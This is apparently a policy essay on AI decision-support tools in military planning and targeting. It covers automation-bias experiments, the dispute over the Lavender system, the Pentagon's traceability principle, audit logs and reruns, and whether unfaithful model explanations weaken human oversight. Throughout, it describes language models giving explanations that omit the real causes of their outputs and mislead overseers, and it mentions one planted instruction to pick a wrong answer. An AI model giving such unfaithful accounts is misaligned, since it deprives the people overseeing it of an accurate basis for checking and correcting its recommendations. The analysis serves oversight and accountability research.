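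The samples also differ in ways unrelated to military training. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying planes doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice may depend on it. The cadets were more sceptical about AI's accuracy. Among civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

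West Point may have taught its cadets this caution, or it may attract cautious people. Testing the same cadets when they arrive and when they graduate would help separate these explanations. But even at graduation, cadets are about 22 and have never commanded a unit in war, and the pilot study shows that caution doesn't always grow with experience.

The cadets resisted wrong advice when they could see that it was wrong, but nobody knows how well they would do when they couldn't. This is the biggest obstacle to applying the result to commanders. Kahn and colleagues had good reason to leave the harder rounds out of their test of automation bias, since one of the plane's three identifying features was hidden and participants couldn't check the advice. But a commander choosing between the coast road, the bridge and the helicopter landing is in much the same position as participants in those rounds.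 In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

The study also doesn't test errors of omission. Participants could not change an answer when they received no advice, so the test can't show whether cadets notice what a system omits.

### Experiments with serving personnel

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky report two experiments that tested a replica of a military targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when many civilians might be harmed. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

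The finding is about relative trust. Suppose officers approved 90% of strikes when human analysts recommended them and 80% of the same strikes when an AI did. That would count as algorithm aversion, but the officers would still be approving most of the AI's recommendations. Comparing approval rates also can't show whether they would notice that a particular target was wrong, which matters more for human oversight than whether they prefer human advice.

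The second experiment added "explainable AI" features, and the gap between human and AI advice disappeared. The features also led to more thoughtful evaluations, according to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). A reader's comment on Schneier's post describes the features as three points of source data for each strike. If that is right, they are closer to the clickable sources that helped people in Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment than to a paragraph of argument. But closing the gap is an improvement only if the AI's recommendations deserve as much trust as the analysts'.

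The most senior participants so far were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked them in October 2023 how far they would trust various kinds of AI in strategic decisions. They trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The results do suggest that officers think about what a system is for. But he measured only stated trust, and in Park and colleagues' experiment stated trust was a poor guide to whether people caught errors.

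### The dispute over Lavender

The Israeli experiment is hard to reconcile with the reports about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* cites six Israeli intelligence officers who said the military used Lavender to generate tens of thousands of human targets. Another reader of Schneier's post quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that mentions reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

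The Israeli military disputes this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes its statement to the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. More recently, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported that trained air force and legal officials help make targeting decisions. The military also acknowledged to the newspaper that people make more mistakes in complex operations when they have less time, as in a hostage rescue in June 2024.

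Relying on a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that its commanders had chosen to accept. According to an NZ Herald article, Lavender gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The article also describes intelligence analysts vetting recommendations before a senior officer adds them to the target bank. But that passage concerns targets such as tunnels and rockets, so it doesn't establish how carefully anyone reviewed the names Lavender produced.

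Outsiders can't resolve the dispute, but if Kahn and colleagues' explanation is correct, both the experimental findings and the reports could be right. If commanders decide that everyone above a certain score is a target, an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds may be following orders rather than showing automation bias. Participants in the experiments were free to say no, and nobody had told them how much error to accept. Training officers to be sceptical would do little about such a policy.

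Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when a system generates targets by the thousand and people approve them in seconds, we can learn very little from a human signature about who is being killed or why. His essay is a polemic, and it assumes the disputed approval times are accurate. If they are, his conclusion holds even for officers with no automation bias, because nobody can examine the evidence against a person in a few seconds.

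### Nobody has tested written reasons on officers

The advice in the West Point experiment was one sentence identifying the plane and another about the adviser's testing. It gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show how explanations affect cadets. Kahn and colleagues note that, according to other research, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

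No published experiment appears to have tested how often serving officers accept wrong recommendations when a language model gives its reasons. The existing results could support opposite guesses. Cadets who are slow to change their minds may be just as slow when the advice comes with a paragraph of argument. But they gave advice more weight after reading one sentence about testing, so they might also take a fluent explanation as a sign of quality.

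A study of modest size could answer this question. Suppose officers accept 8% of wrong recommendations when no reasons are given, as the cadets did. Detecting a rise to 16% would take roughly 260 judgments of wrong recommendations with reasons and 260 without. If each officer judged five wrong recommendations, mixed in with correct ones, 70 officers per group would probably be enough, allowing for the tendency of one person's judgments to be similar.

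Writing the test material would be harder, because a plan, unlike an aircraft, has no agreed right answer. The researchers would have to plant a definite flaw in a plan, such as a bridge that can't bear the weight of the brigade's tanks, and have the model argue for it anyway.

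## What does "traceable" require, and can a model's explanation meet it?

The Pentagon's traceability principle requires that people understand an AI system and that its methods, data and documentation be auditable. It doesn't require the system's reasons for any particular recommendation. A system could therefore meet the principle without writing any explanations, and writing them would not be enough to meet it. The principle still appears to be in force, but the Pentagon has put speed first since January 2026. The department's most detailed rules on understanding and audit apply only to weapons.

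### From proposal to policy

The wording comes from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers. The board worked on its proposal for 15 months, consulted more than 100 experts and tried out its draft in a classified "red team" session. It published the result, *AI Principles*, in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted an edited version in a memorandum of February 21, 2020, and the department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), reprints the adopted text. The two versions of the traceability principle compare as follows:

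| | Board's proposal, 2019 | Adopted text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the wording | "should" | "will" |
| Who must understand | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" |
| How well | "an appropriate understanding" | "an appropriate understanding" |
| What they must understand | Technology, development processes and operational methods | The same |
| What must be transparent and auditable | Methodologies, data sources, design procedure and documentation | Almost word for word the same |

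Two of the other principles are weaker in the adopted text than in the board's version. The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use, but the adopted text leaves out outcomes. The board also wanted the department to take steps to "avoid" unintended bias, and the adopted text says "minimize" instead. There are decent arguments for both changes, since nobody fully controls the outcome of a strike or can remove every bias from a model. But the word "outcomes" would have helped anyone trying to establish responsibility after a strike.

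### What the words cover

The principle doesn't define "relevant personnel". Under the board's wording, only engineers would have needed to understand the system. The adopted wording could also include the commander who acts on a recommendation, the staff officer who typed the request and the lawyer who reviews the strike. If a programme office read the term to mean only its own engineers, the change of wording would be pointless. The principle covers deployment as well as development, and most of the people who deploy a planning tool are not engineers.

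"Appropriate understanding" has no definition either, and presumably depends on the person's job. A tester needs to know how the developers trained and evaluated the model. A commander probably needs to know what the tool is for, which data it uses, how often it has been wrong on similar tasks, and that its explanations may not describe how it actually reached its output. A commander who believes every explanation is faithful has misunderstood the technology, even if the tool performs well.

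An "appropriate" understanding can't mean a complete one, because then no large language model could meet the standard. A model's developers can describe how they trained it, but usually can't say why it gave one answer rather than another.

Methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation must be auditable. These describe how people built the system and how it is supposed to work, and most exist before it makes its first recommendation. The principle doesn't mention individual outputs or the reasons for them. The phrase "operational methods" naturally refers to how the system operates in general, though somebody could stretch it to include how a model arrived at one ranking.

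The clause on data sources poses a more basic problem for commercial language models. Their developers don't publish full lists of their training data, so a contractor who builds a planning tool on such a model doesn't have those records to disclose. The department may have negotiated private access, though there is no public sign of it.

A narrower reading of "data sources" would cover the briefings, maps and databases that the tool consults when it answers. That requirement would be much easier to satisfy, and often more useful. After the strike on the school in Minab, the important question was how old the intelligence was, and a list of a model's training data would not have helped to answer it.

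### Does it apply to planning tools?

The traceability principle, by its own terms, applies to decision-support systems. The Defense Innovation Board wrote its AI principles for both combat and non-combat systems, and the Department of Defense kept that scope. But the principle is set out in a memorandum and has no approval process attached to it. The department's more detailed requirements are in Directive 3000.09, which is about weapons.

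Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the five principles. It also goes further than the traceability principle by requiring designers to use technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel".

The directive's wording requires personnel to be able to explain the technology and its data, not the software to explain itself. A vendor who points to the fluent paragraph under each recommendation has not shown that personnel can do this. The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives "transparent feedback on system status". Such feedback would show an operator whether the system is working properly, but not why it picked a target.

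The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it plainly does not cover a tool that ranks the brigade's three courses of action or a chatbot on GenAI.mil. Maven is harder to classify. Under the directive, a weapon system is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets to engage, even if its software finds, tracks or prioritises them. If Maven counted as part of a weapon system, it would probably belong in that category. Personnel would then have to be able to explain the technology, but Maven would be exempt from the review in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Since Maven fires nothing itself, the department could also reasonably treat it as outside the directive.

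The directive requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms change so much that the old approval no longer covers it, but it requires no review when a planning tool switches from Claude to ChatGPT.

Some analysts want to move the boundary of what counts as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions, and describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The CSIS proposal makes a good deal of sense, because a target list can determine who dies as surely as a missile's guidance software can. It would probably cover some targeting software but not the brigade's planning tool, although sending a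 brigade over the wrong bridge could kill more people than a mistake about one building.

Congress could settle some of what "traceable" requires. In June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put a version of the five principles into statute. Its version of traceability keeps the vaguer part of the principle, "appropriate understanding," but drops "relevant personnel" and the clause about auditable methods and data.

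The bill is also unclear about whether it covers planning tools. Many of its requirements apply to any "artificial intelligence capability", and it puts a capability in the higher of two categories if a failure would severely affect its intended mission. The brigade's tool seems to fit that description. However, the bill's list of exceptions includes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and a contractor's lawyer would surely cite that exception.

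Under the bill, official verification would last three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant" of a verified system. That phrase is fairly clear for a missile, but the department would have to decide what it means for a language model, because two successive versions can share a name and an interface yet differ in how often their explanations give the real reasons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included text that largely follows this bill in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's text would also require systems to record "target selection data and logic", and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

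### Turning the principle into tasks

The department tried to put its principles into practice with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022. The pathway divided the work into 64 tasks, called lines of effort, and assigned them to offices. The tasks included developing tools, training staff and working out how to test systems. In 2023 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office released a toolkit of checklists for project teams, which include instructions to keep logs for traceability. It later released a version for generative AI.

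The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, published a review of this work, *Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2026. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished by April. The department had therefore completed about 55% of them, against its own target of 76% by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. As of February, the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

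The number of finished tasks is a poor guide to traceability. Bureaucracy Times reports that the department tracked whether offices had completed their tasks but did not measure whether AI systems were following the principles. An office can finish a policy memo or a training course without anyone understanding a particular system better. Even if all 64 tasks were complete, that would not show how many of the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February meet the traceability principle.

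The GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said that no requirements for the project matched the department's responsible AI tenets, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Ten selected projects can't represent all 378, but these answers came nearly four years after the pathway, from people who presumably knew the projects well.

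GAO describes the pathway's purpose as building trust to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. That is reasonable when a system deserves trust. But measuring a project's success by users' confidence creates an incentive to add model-written explanations, because these make people more willing to accept recommendations, including wrong ones.

### Is the principle still in force?

The requirement that AI be traceable is apparently still in force. There is no public record of the department withdrawing its AI principles, and the GAO's October review describes them in the present tense as the basis of the department's approach. But newer instructions have weakened their position.

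The Department of War's January 2026 strategy doesn't mention the principles. Its section on "responsible AI" covers ideological bias in models and the limits companies place on military use. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered officials to make it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and to treat this as a primary criterion for buying them. He also told them to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

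Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements that aren't in statute. The traceability principle rests on a memorandum and a directive, so the board could presumably waive documentation or testing that a project does to meet it. There is no public evidence that it has. The metrics Hegseth asked for cover speed of deployment, use and effect on the mission, but not whether users understand what they are using.

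Deploying a model within 30 days doesn't have to violate the principle. A contractor could run the 400-query test of the adversary's name overnight, and developers usually publish some safety documentation along with a new model. The strategy also requires programme managers to have suppliers document their interfaces well enough for other companies to connect to them, and auditors could use the same interfaces to run tests. But officers would need longer to learn where each new model tends to go wrong.

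President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, sits above the department's own policy. It replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden, which had listed gaps in documentation and over-reliance on AI among the risks for agencies to manage. The new memorandum requires agencies to make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines all four terms but doesn't mention traceability.

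Controllability, the closest of the four, is defined as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. Monitoring outcomes is valuable, but it doesn't require understanding the system. A headquarters might notice that a model's target lists had led to several bad strikes and switch it off without learning what was wrong. It would also learn of the problem only after the strikes.

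Parts of the memorandum could support traceability without calling it that. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which should at least mean that someone knows which version is running. Agencies must also develop training on AI's capabilities and limitations. Commanders remain "responsible and accountable", but in context the phrase refers to obligations on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, and the passage doesn't mention strikes.

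Traceability seems the most vulnerable of the five principles because it is the only one without a counterpart in the memorandum. Reliability appears in both, and the memorandum's mention of controllability resembles the principle that AI be governable. Its passage on accountability partly matches the principle of responsibility, and its ban on embedding ideological bias is at least loosely related to the principle on unintended bias.

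Trump gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new version of Directive 3000.09. He also ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex by the same date. As of early December, neither the new directive nor the governance policy appears to be public, though either may exist unpublished. Until a new version appears, the 2023 directive is the best public guide.

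NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the current directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The next version could improve on it by adding some, but it has to be consistent with NSPM-11. If the new version dropped the list of principles, Esper's memorandum would remain in effect, but the principles would lose their main connection to the rules that govern weapons.

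### NATO and the Political Declaration

American allies have adopted similar wording. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle called "explainability and traceability". Like the American principle, it doesn't require reasons for individual outputs, though its name sounds more demanding. Under the NATO principle, applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures, and through verification and validation by NATO or its members.

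The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding, but more than 50 states have endorsed it. It repeats the American principle's list of methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, and calls for these to be transparent to and auditable by "relevant defense personnel". It suits planning tools better than Directive 3000.09 does in two respects. The State Department describes it as covering decision support systems as well as weapons. It also calls for states to train the people who use or approve AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias, which the American principle doesn't mention.

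None of these texts would stop a government from treating a plausible explanation as a sign of understanding, because they all depend on someone's judgment of what is "appropriate" or "sufficient". The people who make that judgment are usually the ones who want to use the system.

### Can a model's account of itself be audit evidence?

A model's recorded explanation is good evidence of what the commander was told, but weak evidence of why the model made its recommendation. An auditor who treats it as an account of the model's reasoning could reach the wrong conclusion, even if the record is perfectly preserved.

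An audit normally compares somebody's account with records that don't depend on it. Accountants, for example, check a company's description of its finances against its invoices. A model-written explanation is like the company's description. Models often leave out a factor that changed their answer, so an auditor needs independent records to check the explanation against.

People also often misreport the causes of their own choices, as psychologists have shown since the 1970s, yet investigators still interview staff officers. That partly supports using model explanations too, but an officer remembers something of the original decision and can be held to a story under questioning. A model has no memory of the earlier run unless the software supplies the text, and even then it reads that text much as an outsider would. If an investigator asks six months later why it ranked the bridge first,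 it will produce a new after-the-fact explanation, perhaps from a different version of the model.

The case for relying on model-written explanations is stronger for calculations, which an auditor can redo from the same documents. A false claim in an explanation can also be useful. If the model cites a reconnaissance report that doesn't exist, the auditor learns that the tool can cite sources that don't exist, which is important whatever produced the ranking.

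Reasoning summaries are a particular problem because they can hide facts that affect who is to blame. Imagine that a model assesses a building as a possible target and writes in its trace that the record on the building is four years old and that it found no newer imagery. A second model shortens this to "checked the site against available records". If the planning software stores only the summary, investigators will probably conclude that the system missed the age of the record, when in fact the first model reported it and the software failed to pass it on. Fixing that fault would require a better display rather than a better model.

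Investigators can do much more if the software keeps a full log of each recommendation. For the brigade's request, this would include:

- the exact briefing, any hidden instructions from the contractor, and every document the tool retrieved
- the model's version and settings
- the full output, including the trace if the contract gives access to it
- for an agent, each search it ran and what came back, including searches that failed
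- what the screen showed, who approved the plan, and how long that person had it open

A log shows that the adversary's name was in the briefing, but not why the model made its recommendation or whether the name affected it. The log is still valuable because an investigator can use it to run the request again with one thing changed, which is impossible if only the recommendation and a paragraph of reasons survive.

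Even then, reruns can't always settle what happened on a single occasion. In the invented test of the brigade's request, the model ranked the bridge first in 70 runs out of 100 under the adversary's real name and in 50 out of 100 under another. Suppose the commander received one of those 70 bridge recommendations, and an investigator wants to know whether the name decided it. At least 20 of the 70 would have come out differently under the other name. At most 50 would have, because only 50 runs in 100 favour a different plan under that name. If the actual recommendation was a typical one of the 70, then:

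$$\frac{70-50}{70} \approx 29\% \;\leq\; P(\text{the name decided it}) \;\leq\; \frac{100-50}{70} \approx 71\%$$

Further reruns would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty doesn't come from the sample size. The investigator could say that the tool is biased, but not that the bias probably caused this recommendation.

Reruns provide clearer evidence when the effect is stronger. If a building appeared on the target list in 80 of 100 reruns with an old intelligence record in the input, and in only 5 of 100 without it, then at least 75 of the 80 listings depended on the record. The investigator could conclude that there was at least a 94% chance that the record caused the actual listing. That would be far better evidence than the model's own statement about whether it relied on the record.

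All of this requires the original model, and companies retire old versions. New models arrive within 30 days of release, so the version used for a strike could be retired long before an inquiry begins. Rerunning Maven's work from the opening days of the Iran campaign would require the version of Claude it used then, and the department has since blacklisted Claude's maker. A contract could require the supplier to keep each version available for some years after its last use. The principle's clause on auditable methods would be a good basis for this requirement, but doesn't state it explicitly.

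### What investigators and lawyers need after a bad strike

Suppose a system lists a building as a target, with the explanation that recent vehicle movements are consistent with a command post. An analyst checks the drone footage at an officer's request and confirms that the vehicles were there. The officer approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a clinic.

A military lawyer deciding whether the officer broke the law would start with what the officer knew. The Defense Innovation Board summarises the rule as requiring commanders to decide in good faith, based on the information available to them and the circumstances at the time. Even if the explanation is unfaithful, it is central evidence of what the officer knew, because the officer read it and acted on it. The lawyer would also ask how long the officer had to decide, whether the building was on a list of protected sites,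 and whether anybody had warned the officer that the tool's explanations could be wrong.

An investigator trying to prevent another such strike needs to know why the system listed the building. Suppose reruns show that the building stays on the list without the vehicle movements but drops off without an old record labeling it a barracks. The officer had checked a true statement about the vehicle movements, but they played no part in the nomination. Much of the responsibility then shifts from the officer to whoever left the old record in the database and whoever fielded the tool without testing its explanations.

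Without the reruns, the inquiry would probably accept the explanation. It might recommend stricter rules for interpreting vehicle movements, and perhaps discipline the analyst. The old record and any others like it would stay in the database, and the system would go on listing buildings because of them. This seems to be the best reason not to accept a model's explanation of its output as evidence of what caused that output.

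The unfaithful explanation could also leave nobody responsible. The officer relied on it in good faith, the analyst's check was accurate, and the contractor can say that a person made the final decision. Holding the officer responsible anyway would punish someone for missing a cause that the explanation left out, though doing so would be simple and would fit the Pentagon's frequent statement that humans make the final decisions. It would also give the people who choose and test such tools little reason to be more careful.

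The department's past record-keeping has fallen well short of what such an inquiry needs. Four years after adopting the traceability principle, the department could not say whether AI had played any part in its 2024 airstrikes in Iraq. A model's faithful explanation would not have helped much, because investigators didn't know whether there was a model to examine.

The Senate committee's proposal to record "target selection data and logic" would be a clear improvement, but the word "logic" may cause trouble. In older software, the logic is a set of rules that an engineer can read. A language model has no such rules, so a contractor could store the model-written explanation instead and claim to have complied. In the clinic case, the sentence about vehicles would then be the official record of the system's logic. Congress could avoid this by requiring contractors to keep the inputs and the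 model version, and to be able to rerun the same request.

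## Is an unfaithful explanation worse than none?

An unfaithful explanation is probably worse than none when people read it instead of the evidence and a mistake would have severe consequences. It may do more good than harm when they would otherwise see only the answer and mistakes are easy to correct. The support for both claims is indirect, because it comes from studies of civilians and from experiments that seldom checked whether the explanations were faithful.

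### How it could weaken oversight

Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a highly plausible explanation can hide its own unfaithfulness and encourage automation bias. Drinkall worries that persuasive justifications and short deadlines will together lead commanders to accept a model's plans passively instead of comparing them. Neither tested this. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Readers spend scarce attention on the explanation.
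2. Because it is fluent, they take it as evidence that the recommendation is good.
3. They stop looking for other evidence.
4. They approve the recommendation with more confidence than they would have had without the explanation.
5. The file then shows a reasoned human decision, although nobody examined what produced the recommendation.

The claim about attention is only partly right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted which university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. A written explanation roughly quadrupled the time they took over the second decision. But in 45% of cases people spent less than five seconds on the explanation, and 87% of those tested missed a hidden instruction in one explanation to pick the wrong answer. They had little reason to read that explanation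 carefully, since the AI agreed with the answer they had already given.

Explanations can also lead people to pay less attention when checking an answer, which may be the bigger problem. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, while another had only an explanation written by a model asked to justify the answer. People with the explanation took 25 seconds per fact and accepted 86.5% of the facts, while people with the article took 46 seconds and accepted 71.5%. The published averages imply that people with the explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong facts, compared with about 26% for people with the article. Irons and colleagues had told the explanation group that a different AI would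 check each answer, so some of their trust was reasonable.

Readers seem to treat style as evidence that an answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The study used old models, including GPT-3.5, and length isn't the same as fluency, but the result fits Park and colleagues' finding that phrases such as "without doubt" made errors harder to spot.

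There is good evidence that people check sources less when they have an explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two documents of evidence one click away. All the documents were opened by 83% of people who had no explanation, and by 55% to 57% of people who had one. The pattern is similar in web searches. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), the median share of searches that ended without a click was 80% when the results included an AI summary and 60% when they didn't, although summaries may appear mostly for questions with short answers.

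Reading less did not clearly lead to worse decisions in Warren and colleagues' experiment. People relied on the AI's wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with a standard explanation and 35.5% with none, a difference that could easily be chance. Some said the explanations had helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. Most people still opened at least some of the evidence, whereas Irons and colleagues' participants were given only the explanation.

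Studies disagree about whether explanations make people more confident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50% but not their confidence. Seeing an explanation as well, either a text or a heat map, raised their confidence slightly but not their accuracy. Neither Irons and colleagues nor Warren and colleagues found that explanations made people more confident in their judgments. An AI's answer alone may make people more confident. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes research by Shaw and Nave in which access to an AI had this effect even though the AI was wrong about half the time.

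A small study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), is more worrying for commanders because it tested how well people understood the model itself. In it, 28 people tried to predict how a model would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. After reading a planning tool's explanations for a month, a commander may similarly feel able to predict when it will go wrong, without being much better at it.

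The claim about misleading records rests more on argument than on experiments. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2022 argument by Green that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how a system could deny someone a benefit and cite factors that had not decided the case. If an official then signs the decision, the file looks complete. Without an explanation, the file would contain only the official's approval, and an inspector could see that the reasons were missing.

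Most of these effects would occur with any persuasive explanation, faithful or not. An unfaithful explanation is worse because a faithful one can expose a bad reason, such as the adversary's name, and that benefit could make up for these effects.

### When the harm outweighs the benefit

Explanations also persuade people to accept good advice, and a system whose good advice goes unused is a waste. An explanation therefore helps only if the extra right advice that people accept is worth more than the extra wrong advice. Let $w$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_W$ be the amounts by which the explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong recommendations. Finally, let $C_W$ be the cost of acting on a wrong recommendation and $C_R$ the cost of rejecting a right one. If the explanation raises acceptance of wrong recommendations at all, it does net harm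 when:

$$\frac{C_W}{C_R} > \frac{1-w}{w} \times \frac{\Delta_R}{\Delta_W}$$

In one set of figures from the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14.1 percentage points and of wrong answers by 5.1. If a system made 1,000 recommendations and 50 were wrong, people would, at those rates, accept about 134 more of the 950 right ones and about 2.5 more of the 50 wrong ones. The explanation would then do net harm only if acting on a wrong recommendation were more than about 53 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. With the paper's other set of figures, rises of 13.6 and 3.8 points, the threshold is 68.

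Neither number is very reliable, because the experiment was so small. If the explanation didn't really raise acceptance of wrong answers, it would never do net harm. If Palod and colleagues are right that such explanations persuade without informing, the explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, and the threshold is 19 however persuasive it is.

The threshold also varies a lot between experiments. The table applies the same formula to four of them, again assuming that 5% of recommendations are wrong. The differences in the fact-checking row were not statistically significant.

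| Experiment | Rise in acceptance of right advice | Rise in acceptance of wrong advice | Cost ratio above which the explanation does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam problems (Palod and colleagues) | 14.1 points | 5.1 points | 53 |
| Trivia (Kim and colleagues) | 11.0 points | 4.6 points | 45 |
| Fact-checking (Warren and colleagues) | 3.3 points | 4.0 points | 16 |
| Checking extracted facts (Irons and colleagues) | 7 points | 33 points | 4 |

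The threshold in the last row is so low mainly because people had the explanation instead of the article. In the exam and trivia experiments, the alternative to the explanation was an answer with no support. So it matters a great deal whether a staff reads the explanation along with the source documents or instead of them.

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave people questions from the American law school admission test. Model-written explanations helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so they would have been worth having however the two kinds of error were weighted. People agreed with the AI's right answers 89.2% of the time with an explanation and 62.5% without one. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time with an explanation and 27.5% without one. However, each group had only 20 people, and in Bansal and colleagues' much larger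 study, experts' explanations made people less likely to find the right answer when the AI was wrong.

### A supply plan and a strike

Suppose a planning tool recommends moving fuel along the coast road. If the staff rejects a good plan, it loses a few hours making another. If it accepts a bad one, some trucks arrive late and others have to turn back, which might be five or ten times as bad. That ratio is far below 53, so at the exam rates the explanation would be useful even if it were unfaithful. But it is above 4, so the staff shouldn't read the explanation instead of the fuel tables. The ratio would be much higher if an attack depended on the fuel arriving on time.

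A strike on a building is usually different, because a valid target that an officer rejects will probably still be there tomorrow for an analyst to look at again, whereas nobody can undo a strike on a clinic approved by mistake. A ratio of 53 would mean that hitting an occupied clinic was only as bad as delaying strikes on 53 valid targets by a day. Most people would surely consider it much worse, and on their view the explanation does net harm even at the exam rates.

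In some strikes, rejecting a correct recommendation could kill as many people as approving a wrong one, for example if the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a town. The ratio of these harms might then be close to 1, and an explanation that persuaded a hesitant officer to act could save lives.

Drinkall, drawing on a synthesis of leaked documents and testimony, describes how US forces already estimate how many civilians a strike will kill. Strikes expected to kill more than a set number, which was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. This rule gives little protection against an unfaithful explanation, because the estimate may assume that the system has identified the target correctly. If everyone mistakes a clinic for a command post, they may expect few or no civilian deaths.

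The exam rates may not apply to either decision. Palod and colleagues' participants lost the same 25 cents whether they accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. An officer who thinks the first mistake is a hundred times worse will presumably accept fewer answers, right or wrong. The participants also couldn't work out most of the answers themselves, while a logistics officer knows a good deal about fuel.

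The benefit may be much smaller in practice, too. Participants who saw only the answer rejected about 40% of the right ones, so there was plenty of room to improve. Officers who use a system that is right 95% of the time will probably accept most of its advice already. If they accepted 97% of right recommendations without an explanation, adding one could lead them to accept at most 28 or 29 more of the 950. If it still led them to accept 2.5 more wrong ones, the threshold would fall to about 11. Acceptance of wrong advice would probably have less room to rise too, so the true threshold could be higher.

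The formula also treats each recommendation separately. It leaves out the false beliefs a commander may form about the system from unfaithful explanations, and the possibility that many of the 50 wrong recommendations share a cause.

### Checkable claims and sound arguments

An unfaithful explanation can still help people catch mistakes. If the explanation for a plan gives a bridge's weight limit as 70 tonnes and an engineer knows it is 40, the staff will reject the plan, whether or not the limit influenced the model. Similarly, Arcuschin and colleagues write in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that reasoning traces are often more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones, because a trace may omit crucial parts of how the model reached its decision.

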